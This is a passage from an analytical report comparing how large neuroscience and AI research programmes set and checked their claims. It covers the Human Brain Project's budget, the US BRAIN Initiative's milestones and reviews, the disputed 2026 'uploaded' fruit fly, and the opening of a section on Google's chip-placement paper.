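
The lower figure is much more likely to be right. In the project's slides from 2015, all past and planned Commission grants total €481 million. In 2018 the EU added €25 million for supercomputing, which covered half the cost of that programme. That brings the total to €506 million, well short of €607 million. The other €201 million presumably came from national governments and partner institutions. If so, the assessment overstates the EU's contribution by about half.

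On either reading, the HBP received far less than the €1 billion that politicians and reporters had associated with it. The shortfall may explain why some parts of the project were underdeveloped, but it cannot explain the missing brain simulation if a full replica is not achievable, as the consortium itself concluded. Frégnac adds that the project filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start, and that its planned budget for administration was as large as its budget for theoretical neuroscience. He could not find out how much it eventually spent on administration.

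The Graphene flagship, which won the same contest in 2013, has much clearer results. According to its final report, cited by Frégnac, it delivered 60–70% of the specific applications it had promised. Seventeen spin-off companies raised more than €130 million from private investors. An economic study commissioned by the flagship projected that it would add €3.8 billion to the EU's economy and create 38,400 jobs between 2014 and 2030. Because the flagship commissioned the study and part of that period is still to come, the projection deserves the same caution as the HBP's user figures.

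The graphene project and the HBP differed in reported success partly because they had different kinds of goals. The graphene researchers could list possible products in advance and later count how many they had made. Nobody could draw up such a list for understanding the brain, though the HBP could have done so for its atlas, computers and medical tools. Frégnac thinks the HBP probably brought a lower economic return than the graphene project, but he knew of no comparable study of the HBP that could confirm this.

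## How the US BRAIN Initiative set its goals

The United States announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in 2013, the year the Human Brain Project began. It grew out of a proposal to record every spike from every neuron in a brain, which was about as ambitious as Henry Markram's plan to simulate one. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asked a group of neuroscientists to rework the goals at the start, and no boycott followed. When the group finished, NIH had budgeted $40 million for the first year, less than 1% of what the group later requested.

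### The Brain Activity Map

In September 2011, 25 scientists met at an English country house to discuss what nanoscience could do for neuroscience. In the last session, Rafael Yuste of Columbia University proposed recording "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit, as he recalls in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (2017). He argued that brains work through large groups of neurons acting together, so studying one neuron at a time was like watching a screen one pixel at a time. Several people objected that the plan was impossible, would cost too much or would produce more data than they could handle. The geneticist George Church replied that critics had said the same about the Human Genome Project. Markram later used the same argument for the HBP.

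That evening Yuste, Church and three others drafted a proposal for what they called the Brain Activity Map and sent it to the White House science office, which replied the same day. The written versions set goals beyond mapping a single circuit. *Neural Circuit Mapping Project* (Yuste, Alivisatos and colleagues, 2012) set the ultimate goal of recording all the activity of every neuron in the brain at once. Another white paper, *The Whole Brain Activity Map*, specified the human brain and aimed to produce its "functional connectome", a map of how its neurons act on one another.

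Six of the scientists made their case in the journal *Neuron* in June 2012. Alzforum's *Proposed Brain Activity Map Seeks to Crack Neuronal Code* reported that, at the White House's request, the scientists would not discuss what the project might cost. So the American project also began in private, among a few enthusiasts and officials.

The proposers had moderated the claim by March 2013. In *The Brain Activity Map*, Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues (2013) wanted to record "most, or even all" neurons in a circuit and "possibly eventually whole brains". They expected to reach tens of thousands of neurons within 5 years, at least ten times as many by year 10, and a million by year 15. A million neurons would cover a zebrafish's brain or an area of a mouse's cortex, but only about 1/86,000 of a human brain. They gave no date for recording a whole human brain. They expected economic benefits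 comparable to the $800 billion they attributed to the Human Genome Project, but offered no calculation for their own project.

### Was the goal worth reaching?

Partha Mitra of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the plan was mistaken even if the technology worked. In *What’s Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal*, published in Scientific American, he pointed out that the methods required opening the skull, which ruled out using them on healthy people. His main objection was that the goal was incoherent, because spikes depend partly on what an animal sees and does. Scientists would have to record all of that too, and each animal has a different history. Scientists want to know what a brain could do, but even a complete record would show only what one brain had done. Mitra wrote that a tape recorder can play back every English sentence someone has spoken, but nobody would say it knows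 English.

Mitra also rejected the argument that collective behaviour can be studied only by recording every neuron. Physicists worked out the laws of heat before they could describe the motion of molecules in detail, and most of that detail turned out not to matter. In his view, the rules of brain activity come from the wiring and the properties of individual cells, which the proposal neglected.

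The tape-recorder argument is strong against recording alone but weaker against the whole proposal, because the group also wanted to stimulate neurons individually, which can show how a circuit responds to conditions that did not arise naturally. In proposing an alternative, Mitra wrote that wiring and cell physiology would "in principle" predict every spike, but this was close to Blue Brain's approach and would be just as hard to validate. He was also mapping the circuits of the mouse brain, so he was recommending more of the kind of work he already did.

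Other scientists complained that the project might take funding from the rest of neuroscience, according to Scientific American's *Harvard's Whitesides Gives Brilliant Critique of Mammoth U.S. Brain Project*. Alivisatos and colleagues had written that it was essential not to take funds from existing programmes, but they could not guarantee that this wouldn't happen.

### How the working group rewrote it

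President Obama launched the initiative on 2 April 2013 without a detailed scientific plan. NIH's director, Francis Collins, asked 15 scientists led by Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford to write one. They included Eve Marder and Terry Sejnowski, who had both criticised Blue Brain. None of the five people who drafted the first proposal for the initiative were in the group, but Sejnowski and two other members, Karl Deisseroth and John Donoghue, had co-written the March 2013 article. Yuste writes that there was no conflict of interest because none of the originators took part.

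The group held four workshops with time for public comments in the summer of 2013 and published a draft that September. It then held an open meeting at the Society for Neuroscience's conference and consulted the society's leaders and the presidents of clinical societies. The final plan, NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), appeared the following June. It listed every member's name, unlike the jury's decision to fund the HBP.

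The group did not adopt the goal of recording every neuron. It wrote that whether a neuroscientist would want such a record was "a subject of debate", and proposed experiments to find out. In the 1980s, researchers using voltage-sensitive dyes had seen more than 100 neurons become active when a sea slug withdrew its gill, yet other experiments suggested that just a few neurons could control the movement. Complete or nearly complete recordings from a few simple circuits would show how much the extra neurons add. The group proposed recording as many neurons as possible in a single zebrafish for several hours, then mapping the wiring of the same brain. The wiring map also addressed Mitra's complaint about neglecting anatomy.

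The plan had seven priorities: cell types, wiring maps, recording, stimulation, theory, human neuroscience, and combining the other six to explain thought and behaviour. The budget years 2016 to 2020 were mainly for building tools, and 2021 to 2025 mainly for using them. The group wanted funding to rise to $400 million a year in the first period and continue at $500 million a year in the second. R&D World's *NIH Embraces Bold Vision for BRAIN Initiative* (2014) put the total at $4.5 billion over 12 years. The group admitted that it had not analysed the costs in detail and that its estimates were "extremely optimistic".

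Many of the milestones had numbers and dates. Instruments should be able to record 10,000 to 100,000 neurons in a behaving mammal within the first five years, and 1 to 10 million within ten. This timetable was faster than the one Alivisatos and colleagues had proposed, so the group had raised their intermediate targets while dropping their largest claim. It was more cautious about people, and more cautious than Markram, who gave a date in 2009 with no better grounds. It wrote that "no milestones or timelines are possible" for a non-invasive way to see the activity of individual cells across the human brain.

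The group still made grand claims in its preamble, comparing the project to the Apollo programme and predicting a leap that "will change human society forever". Yuste did not think he had lost the argument. He writes that the plan "aligned very well with our thinking", and that its key goals of recording, manipulating and analysing the activity of circuits "were ours". The group kept most of the original research programme, added other fields, and dropped the promise that had attracted attention.

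### The review of 2019

Collins appointed a second working group in 2018 to check progress and update the plan. It held public workshops and three town-hall meetings, and twice invited written comments. Its report, *The Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Initiative 2.0* (NIH, 2019), assessed each priority.

| Priority | Example of what the 2014 plan asked for | Verdict in 2019 |
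|---|---|---|
| Cell types | A census of cell types in key brain regions | "Faster than anticipated" |
| Wiring maps | Tracing cells in microscope images 100 to 1,000 times faster | "Substantial progress" |
| Recording | 1 to 10 million neurons in a behaving mammal | "Good progress" |
| Stimulation | Tools to control chosen types of cell | "Considerable progress" |
| Theory | New methods for modelling and data analysis | Achieved "many of its goals" |
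| Human neuroscience | Research networks built around consenting patients | "Poised for much progress" |
| Combining the other six | A mechanistic understanding of mental function | Likely to see "substantial growth" |

In their summary verdicts, the reviewers did not judge any priority to be behind schedule, and the last two verdicts are forecasts. On stimulation, they wrote that all the major goals were "in the process of being completed", which could describe almost any goal once work on it has begun. NIH had commissioned the review of its own programme, as the European Commission did with the HBP.

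The reviewers' criticisms were mild and mostly about organisation. They said that researchers needed incentives and dedicated money to share data, that theorists and experimenters needed to work together more closely, and that the workforce needed a wider range of expertise and backgrounds. They advised NIH to stay on its "productive path" but to balance small laboratories with large teams. They also revised the goals for each priority and added an eighth priority, the organisation of science. A companion report covered ethics.

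They also proposed a set of large, risky "transformative projects", including an atlas of human brain cells and a complete map of the mouse brain. In 2014 the first group had estimated that reconstructing one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, would take 10,000 person-years and cost more than $100 million. At that rate the whole brain would cost over $50 billion, so the mouse map depended on much better software.

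### Atlases, connectomes and a shrinking budget

The cell census has made the most progress. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*, a 2018 account, describes a network of laboratories that planned to spend $250 million over five years studying cell types in human, monkey and mouse brains. In 2023 the network published an atlas of the whole mouse brain with about 5,300 cell types and a first draft of a human atlas with more than 3,000. These totals depend on how finely software divides cells by their gene activity, and biologists do not yet know what most of the types do.

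The main wiring maps are of flies and small pieces of mouse brain. BRAIN Initiative grants helped pay for the first connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in 2024. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA as part of the initiative, published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and by then people had corrected it for only a small fraction of the cells. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive, much as the 2014 group had proposed for a zebrafish.

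The initiative's annual budget grew to $680 million by 2023 but fell to $321 million in 2025, 36% below what the 2014 plan had requested for that year, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Much of the drop came from the decline of temporary funding under a 2016 law, which Congress did not replace, and the drop was not a penalty for missed milestones. Early in 2026, a bill in Congress proposed adding $108 million. The initiative has also lost leaders. One of the two institutes that direct it has had only an acting director since June 2024, and the Trump administration removed the head of the other.

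In November 2025, NIH published *Inventing the Future*, a plan for the initiative's next decade. Its four priorities are combining the initiative's databases, treating disease by targeting specific circuits, studying the human brain, and linking neuroscience with AI. This time no outside scientists led the work. Ngai, the initiative's director, asked roughly 100 people who work for it to "dream big", then sent the results to outside researchers for comment. J. Anthony Movshon of New York University told The Transmitter that the plan was scientifically reasonable but vague about how to reach its goals: "It doesn't give you something to argue with." Joshua Sanes, a member of the 2014 group, doubted that the United States would achieve the goals in ten years if current politics continued.

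### Could the goals fail?

Outsiders cannot check the initiative's broadest goals, because nobody can say by what date it should have produced a "comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function", or how anyone would recognise it. They can, however, check several of the milestones set under those goals.

Researchers have reached the lower end of the recording target. In 2021, Demas, Vaziri and colleagues reported recording about a million neurons in the cortex of awake mice, seven years before the date the proposers had set for that number. They took only about two images a second, far too few to separate individual spikes, but the milestone did not specify a speed.

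The 2014 group also wanted researchers to record every neuron in a transparent animal, such as a worm or a fly larva, during natural behaviour by 2020. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing that report, states that no experiment has yet recorded more than 95% of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to see single spikes. Researchers have used slower calcium signals to record much of the brain in small animals, so whether they missed this target depends on what counts as recording.

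Data sharing is a clearer failure. The 2014 group asked for "public, integrated repositories", and the 2019 reviewers repeated the concern. By the time of the new plan, the initiative had nearly 12 petabytes of data in nine disconnected repositories, according to Ngai.

The group had written that it did not expect researchers to reach every milestone on time, and Newsome told reporters "We won't reach all of these goals", as Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed* reported. This was honest, but it also means that missing any single milestone could not discredit the programme. Like the HBP, the initiative revised its goals along the way, but its original milestones, unlike the HBP's, were specific enough for others to compare with the results.

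### Process or subject?

A project to build tools is less likely to fail publicly than a project to build a brain, because a better electrode is useful even if nobody ever explains consciousness. The BRAIN Initiative's focus on tools helps explain why it has had no embarrassing deadline like Markram's, since the public never expected a finished product by a particular date.

The focus on tools does not explain why the early objections faded, because the Brain Activity Map was about tools too. Alivisatos and colleagues called it "essentially a technology-building research program", and Mitra still thought its central goal made no sense. Between 2013 and 2014 the subject changed little, but different people set the goals and more kinds of neuroscientist could expect to benefit. The working group added anatomy, molecular biology and human studies, while the HBP's board provoked its critics by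 cutting a branch of neuroscience. By 2017, according to Yuste, the initiative was funding more than 400 laboratories. It funded them largely through competitive grants, which the signatories of the 2014 letter had wanted as a fallback in Europe.

The calm may therefore be due as much to the wide distribution of money as to the quality of the consultation. The two occurred together, and one American project and one European project are too few to separate their effects. Calm is also weak evidence that a programme's claims are sound, since scientists who receive its grants have little reason to attack those claims. The working group's more important achievement was to put its doubts about the largest claim in writing, and to propose experiments that could test it, before NIH had committed billions of dollars.

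Researchers have since revived the original ambition on a smaller scale. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2026) proposes starting with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and moving on to the zebrafish, the mouse and perhaps the human. Scientists have had the worm's connectome for decades and can now record and stimulate its neurons one by one. But the existing data sets come from different worms and are too small to build a model of the whole worm from the interactions of its neurons.

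## The "uploaded" fruit fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking around a sandpit, stopping to clean its antennae and then feeding on a slice of banana. Points of light in the shape of its brain flickered next to the fly. "We've uploaded a fruit fly", Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X on 8 March. Eon had connected an existing simulation of a fly's brain to an existing virtual body that could already walk and groom. The simulated brain helped to select among a few actions, but it did not compute the leg movements.

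Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder who advises the company, had posted the first version of the video a couple of days earlier. According to The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". He also wrote in his announcement that the fly was "not an animation" but "a copy of a biological brain", according to Tangermann's *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" and cited "91% behavior accuracy".

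Eon next aimed to emulate a mouse within two years. Wissner-Gross wrote that after the fly, the mouse was a question "of scale, not of kind". But the fly model depended on a complete connectome, and researchers had mapped only small pieces of a mouse's brain. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) summarises an interview of 9 March in which he said that people could move their minds to the cloud in 5 to 10 years. Eon was raising money at the time. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Andregg is more careful about human brains. He gives no date and names the modelling of neurons as the biggest uncertainty, which also applies to the fly.

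### How the demonstration worked

The best source on the method is Eon Systems' 10 March post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It is much more cautious than the announcements and describes the work as integrating published models.

The brain model is the network of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) presented in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Philip Shiu now works for Eon. Each neuron in the model excites or inhibits its targets based on a prediction of which chemical transmitter it uses. The body comes from Wang-Chen, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroMechFly v2, simulating embodied sensorimotor control in adult Drosophila*. It has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics program called MuJoCo calculates its movements. A third model,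 by Lappalainen and colleagues, predicts activity in the fly's visual system.

Eon ran these models in a loop. When virtual dust builds up on the fly, for example, the program activates the brain model's touch-sensing neurons for the antennae. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and spikes spread through the network. The program reads the activity of a few output cells, including descending neurons that make real flies groom. If those cells are active, the program triggers a controller in the body model that moves the forelegs over the antennae. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

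| Behaviour | Output cells that Eon reads |
|---|---|
| Turning | Descending neurons DNa01 and DNa02 |
| Walking forward | Descending neuron oDN1 |
| Grooming the antennae | Antennal descending neurons |
| Feeding | Motor neuron MN9, which moves the proboscis |

A descending neuron carries signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) reports about 1,300 descending neurons and about 20,000 neurons in the cord. In a living fly, the cord turns commands from the brain into coordinated steps of six legs. Eon did not simulate the cord. It compares the model's output cells to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which can be used to predict what the car will do without simulating the engine. The analogy is fair for a model of steering, but an emulation is supposed to include the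 nerve cord as well.

Eon also set by hand how strongly each event in the virtual world activates the sensory neurons, and how much each output cell affects the body. In its post, Eon acknowledged that these choices are "somewhat arbitrary" in effect and that a real fly's responses also depend on hunger, learning and hormones, which the model largely leaves out. The flickering lights in the video, the part that looked most like a working brain, came from activity in the visual system. Eon described this activity as "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

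### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reports disagree about whether Eon used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This matters because a program that has learned to imitate a fly may look like one even if it doesn't work like a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon used the method to connect the parts of its simulation. Wissner-Gross wrote that the fly was "not a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology", and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* also contrasted Eon's work with projects that use such methods.

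According to Eon's post, the company set the links between brain and body by hand, so no learning took place there. But the leg movements come from controllers trained through "imitation learning", which means they learned to copy real flies. The review *Embodied sensorimotor control* classes imitation learning as a family of reinforcement learning methods, which may explain The Transmitter's wording. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a critique from the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, instead calls the movements "hard-coded routines". Eon did not release its code with the video, so exactly how the controllers acquired their skills remains unsettled.

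On any of these accounts, the connectome did not produce the gait. Even if Wissner-Gross's denial was accurate about the link between brain and body, it was misleading, because controllers that imitate a fly moved the legs viewers were watching.

### Why the video could not support the claim

Preserving Hope's essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the connectome by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The same controllers would carry out the commands, and the video would look much the same. The essay has good evidence for this, because the developers of NeuroMechFly v2 had already published a video of their virtual fly doing a similar task without a connectome.

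A viewer could not tell from the fly's behavior whether the brain model was working well. The Carboncopies Foundation notes that the fly met its tasks in the virtual world one at a time, so there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. The body's controllers could also turn a noisy or badly timed signal into a neat step.

The brain model may still have contributed to the fly's behaviour. In their 2024 paper, Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's taste neurons and correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Feeding is also the most convincing behaviour in Eon's demonstration, because the signal has to travel from the taste neurons through the connectome to a motor neuron that moves the mouthparts. If the signal reaches that motor neuron only when there is sugar, the wiring is selecting the action.

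Eon could have tested this by shuffling the connections, keeping the hand-set links and running the fly again, but its post reports no such control experiment. The result might well have favoured Eon, because a shuffled network would connect dust to grooming only by chance. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. He is probably right about walking, since the controllers handle most of it, but a random network would be less likely to choose the right action at the right time.

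It is also unclear how much of the fly's search for food came from its simulated brain. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a hobbyist's attempt to rebuild the demonstration, in which sugar-sensing neurons did not drive the fly towards food as the hobbyist had hoped. This is weak evidence, because the hobbyist had to guess many details that Eon had not published. But Eon's post also doesn't explain what activates the neuron for forward walking.

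The Verge's reporter, who had studied animal behaviour for a master's degree, could not work out what the 91% figure measured. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, noted that Eon had not explained it in its post. He also pointed out that the virtual fly does not fly, and said the company should have compared it with real flies using "clearly defined metrics".

Eon's claim to be first also depends on its qualifiers. Other researchers had published a model in 2024 that joined a worm's simulated brain to a body and an environment. Eon's claim was about "multiple behaviors", and its combination of models may well have been new. Preserving Hope suggests nobody in the field would have objected if Eon had announced the first closed loop between these kinds of fly brain and body models.

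### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A memorable criticism came from Bingni Brunton of the University of Washington. Eon had approached her and her colleague John Tuthill in early 2025 about working together, but they did not collaborate. She later saw the company present its virtual fly on a conference poster, and had also reviewed several grant applications for similar projects. In December 2025, three months before Eon's video, her team began building a deliberately absurd animal. When the video appeared, she hurried to add the animal to a conference talk and worked on the paper during the flight. The paper came out about two weeks after Eon's announcement.

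Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the brain of the worm *C. elegans* to the body of a fly. Like the sphinx of myth, the result combined parts of different animals. Information flowed through it as follows:

148 body sensors → random mixing → 302 worm neurons → trained decoder → 42 leg actuators

The sensors measured the angles of the fly's legs and body and how fast these angles were changing. The team fed random mixtures of these readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without matching any sensor to a suitable cell. Activity spread through the worm's connectome, in which the number of synapses set the strength of each connection. An artificial neural network, the decoder, reduced the activity of the worm's motor neurons to 16 numbers and converted these into forces at the leg joints. Unlike Eon, the team used the body model that Vaxenburg and colleagues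 had described in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*.

The team used reinforcement learning to train the decoder to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies, without changing the worm's connections. After training, the fly's body walked with natural joint angles and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues conclude that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity".

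That conclusion undermines the idea, encouraged by Eon's video, that lifelike movement shows a brain has been copied faithfully. But the sphinx's decoder had to learn a mapping from the worm's neurons to the leg joints, while Eon set its links by hand and sent simple commands to controllers that could already make the body walk. The sphinx therefore can't show whether Eon's fly would have behaved the same way with the wrong connectome.

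### What the reviewers found

The journal eLife published *The digital sphinx* with three reviews on 17 August 2026. Its editors called the work "valuable" and the evidence for the basic point "solid", but wanted more analysis. One reviewer complained that the target was undefined. Eon had published no paper or code, so Brunton's team had to choose its own task, model and training method. This was mostly Eon's fault, but it limits what the sphinx can show about the company's fly.

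Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning happened in the decoder, but they never tested one. The same reviewer asked them to try a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system in place of the worm's brain. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had told The Transmitter that the value of the sphinx was to prompt other researchers to ask whether a random network could do the same, so its creators should have run that test themselves.

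Two reviewers also questioned whether the sphinx was as meaningless as Brunton and colleagues claim. Worms wriggle and flies step in rhythm, so the decoder may have used real rhythms in the worm's circuits to time the steps. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythmic activity in their network to signals from the moving legs. They may be right, and testing a shuffled connectome would help settle the question. If a network without the worm's wiring produced equally good walking, the worm's natural rhythms could not be the explanation. The main warning stands even if those rhythms did help, because that would not show that the team had simulated a fly's brain.

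One of these reviewers suspected that the trick would be harder with less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight. The reviewer also asked how Brunton's team could have recognised a meaningless model if it had contained a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections. The paper does not answer this question, and Blue Brain faced the same validation problem. Another reviewer noted that much of the criticism of Eon also applies to more rigorous academic models that use reinforcement learning to fill gaps in the biology.

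eLife lists the paper as "Not revised", and the reviews appear without a reply from the team. Still, this was a better form of criticism than Henry Markram's letter about IBM's cat-scale simulation. Brunton's team released its code, so anyone who doubts the result can run the model, including the missing controls.

### What counts as an upload

Uploading an animal usually means moving its mind into a computer, so that the program is in some sense the same individual. Preserving Hope compares this to uploading a photograph, where the file on the computer is the photograph and a rough sketch would not count. By that standard, an uploaded fly should respond to unfamiliar situations as the original would have, and scientists should be able to trust the results of experiments on it.

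Whole-brain emulation is the leading proposal for mind uploading. The Carboncopies Foundation's definition requires an emulation to recreate a system's internal dynamics only "at some level of detail", and nobody yet knows how much detail is enough for a brain. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, told The Verge that people should never use the phrase "uploaded animal", because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal. The word "uploaded" also suggests a transfer, but a program can run in 10,000 copies at once.

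Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge put the criticism to him. He said that Eon had never called the fly a perfect replica and that there were "different levels" of upload. Emulation can reasonably be seen as a matter of degree, since models can include more or less of the biology, but his post on 8 March didn't specify a level, and Eon had not published a scale on which to place the fly. Two days later, the company wrote that it was still drafting a framework for specifying how faithful emulations and uploads are.

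Preserving Hope adds that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, so was the 2024 brain model on its own, along with any other model that uses a map of neural connections. The term would then cover ordinary computational neuroscience, and researchers would need a new word for what Eon says it wants to achieve.

Andregg also told The Verge that Eon and its academic collaborators thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc." But Eon's post says that vision has little effect on the fly's behaviour. The sensory inputs are numbers that activate chosen neurons, and those neurons' responses are not evidence of experience.

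Shiu conceded more, telling The Transmitter that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model". "Embodied model" is accurate, but "digital twin" is too strong if it means a model of a particular individual, which is how scientists in the Human Brain Project used the term. Eon's program does not model any individual fly, because it combines data from several animals and its visual model is a trained network built on a repeated circuit template.

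### Tests for a real upload

Critics proposed several tests that would provide better evidence than a video:

| Test | Proposed by | Result for Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the connectome with a random or shuffled network | Cowley and an eLife reviewer | None reported |
| Compare behaviour with that of real flies on defined measures | Bates | 91%, with no explanation |
| Compare the activity of neurons with recordings from living flies, both during tasks and at rest | Carboncopies Foundation | None reported |
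| Look for the fly's internal compass | Carboncopies Foundation and Preserving Hope | None reported |
| Check that responses change with the animal's internal state | Carboncopies Foundation | The model largely omits internal state |
| Look for one individual's memories | Carboncopies Foundation | None reported, and the model does not learn |
| Present situations that the designers did not plan for | Preserving Hope | None reported |

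The random network is the easiest test to run, and it would at least show whether the wiring matters. The compass is a more demanding test. In a real fly, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns, and its position represents the direction the fly is facing. A body controller could not produce this result, because the signal would have to appear inside the brain model. A working compass would still support only one part of the claim.

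A model that kept a particular fly's memories would come closest to what people mean by an upload. To test for this, researchers could train a fly to avoid a smell, map its brain, and build a model from the map. They would then check whether the model avoids the smell when models of untrained flies do not. The 2024 brain model has no learning rules, and its simplified synapses may not capture what the original fly had learned.

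Andregg explained that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons that control the legs because the connectome it used covered only the brain. Researchers have since published connectomes that include the nerve cord, so a new version could simulate the cord instead of borrowing a walking controller. But Brunton and colleagues caution that scientists still have to identify thousands of sensory and motor neurons in these connectomes and connect them correctly to muscles and sensors.

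### The warning and the correction

Before the announcement, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately raised the main objection with Eon. According to Mindplex, he wrote afterwards that his "most important (unheeded) advice" was not to declare an upload without very good evidence. Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted his comment. Hayworth wants uploading to succeed, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the idea. He accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory" from the scientists who will one day achieve it. Shiu also knew that validation was difficult, since he had taken part in a 2025 Carboncopies Foundation workshop on it.

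Not every adviser objected. Anders Sandberg said it would be exciting to see what worked and what didn't. Mindplex's writer agreed that "uploaded" was overhype but thought the experiment worth celebrating. Bates understood that hype can help a company raise money. Preserving Hope guessed that only a few hundred neuroscientists would have read Eon's technical post on its own, while the claim of an upload reached millions of people. Frégnac had described the same incentive in brain simulation, though Eon was appealing to investors and the public instead of a government.

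The correction was fast compared with earlier cases. Eon published its caveats within two days of Andregg's post, The Verge reported the experts' doubts about a week later, and the sphinx followed within the month. Formal reviews of the sphinx took five more months. But the correction was unlikely to reach most of the original audience. Carboncopies Foundation says the posts drew millions of views, and Elon Musk had responded with "wow". No one has measured how many viewers later saw a correction, and Andregg did not withdraw the claim.

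The story was still circulating on 21 April, when ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix* (2026) reposted Tangermann's article, including its claim that the fly was "not an animation". In September, a new connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord inspired hobbyists to post videos of virtual flies playing the games Doom and Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) welcomed the public interest but felt he had to add that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a complete loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly had admitted that it was overtrained on one track and could not play others.

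In December, Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) noted that Eon's fly could not form memories. It still described the fruit fly as the first animal with "a working digital brain" and repeated the 91% figure.

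## Google's chip-design paper in Nature

Unlike Eon Systems, which announced its fly with a video and no paper, Google published its claim about chip design in *Nature*. In the June 2021 paper, *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI system that arranged the parts of a computer chip in under six hours. They wrote that its layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Researchers outside Google have since found that older methods usually do better on public chip designs. But Google's main evidence comes from its own confidential chips, which nobody outside the company can test.

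### The task and the method

Engineers divide a chip into blocks. A large block can contain millions of standard cells, which are tiny circuits that each do a simple operation, and hundreds of macros, which are much bigger components and mostly memory. The macros must not overlap, and they have to leave room for the cells and the wires. Long wires slow signals down and use more power. A program can estimate the wire needed to join a group of parts from the smallest rectangle that encloses them:

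wire length ≈ (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

The only reliable way to judge a layout is to place every cell and route every wire, which is too slow to repeat thousands of times. Google's system therefore minimises a substitute called the proxy cost. With the weights that later testers used, it is

proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how crowded the parts are, and congestion how crowded the wires are.

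The system first groups the standard cells into clusters and divides the block into a grid. A neural network then places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square. Another program positions the clusters as if springs connected them, and calculates the proxy cost. The network learns by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward only after placing the last macro, and the reward is higher when the cost is lower. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits Google with the first use of reinforcement learning for this task but criticises the method's "low sample efficiency", meaning that it needs many attempts to learn.

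Google trained the network on 20 blocks for 48 hours, a step it calls pre-training, before using the network on new blocks. The six hours claimed in the paper cover only the work on each new block.

### What the paper left out

The paper's main table compared Google's system with human designers and RePlAce, an academic placement program, on five blocks. The system had the smallest worst-case timing violation, a measure of how late the slowest signal arrives, on all five. But its total timing violations were larger than the human designers' on three blocks, by 73% on one of them. The claim about "all key metrics" was inflated even by the paper's own results.

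At least four of the five blocks came from Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the company's AI chips, and Google did not release them. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) lists other gaps. The paper did not give the number, sizes or shapes of the macros in each block, or say how skilled the human designers were and how long they had worked. Google later explained that these designers had used commercial placement software, so the "human" baseline was partly automated. The authors had promised their code on request, and Google published it seven months after the paper. However, it supplied two important functions only as compiled programs that outsiders could not read. The paper also did not mention that the system used positions from commercial software when it grouped the cells.

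*Nature*'s reviewers noticed that the paper lacked results on public benchmarks, which are standard in this field, and asked for them. The journal published the paper without them.

### The critique inside Google

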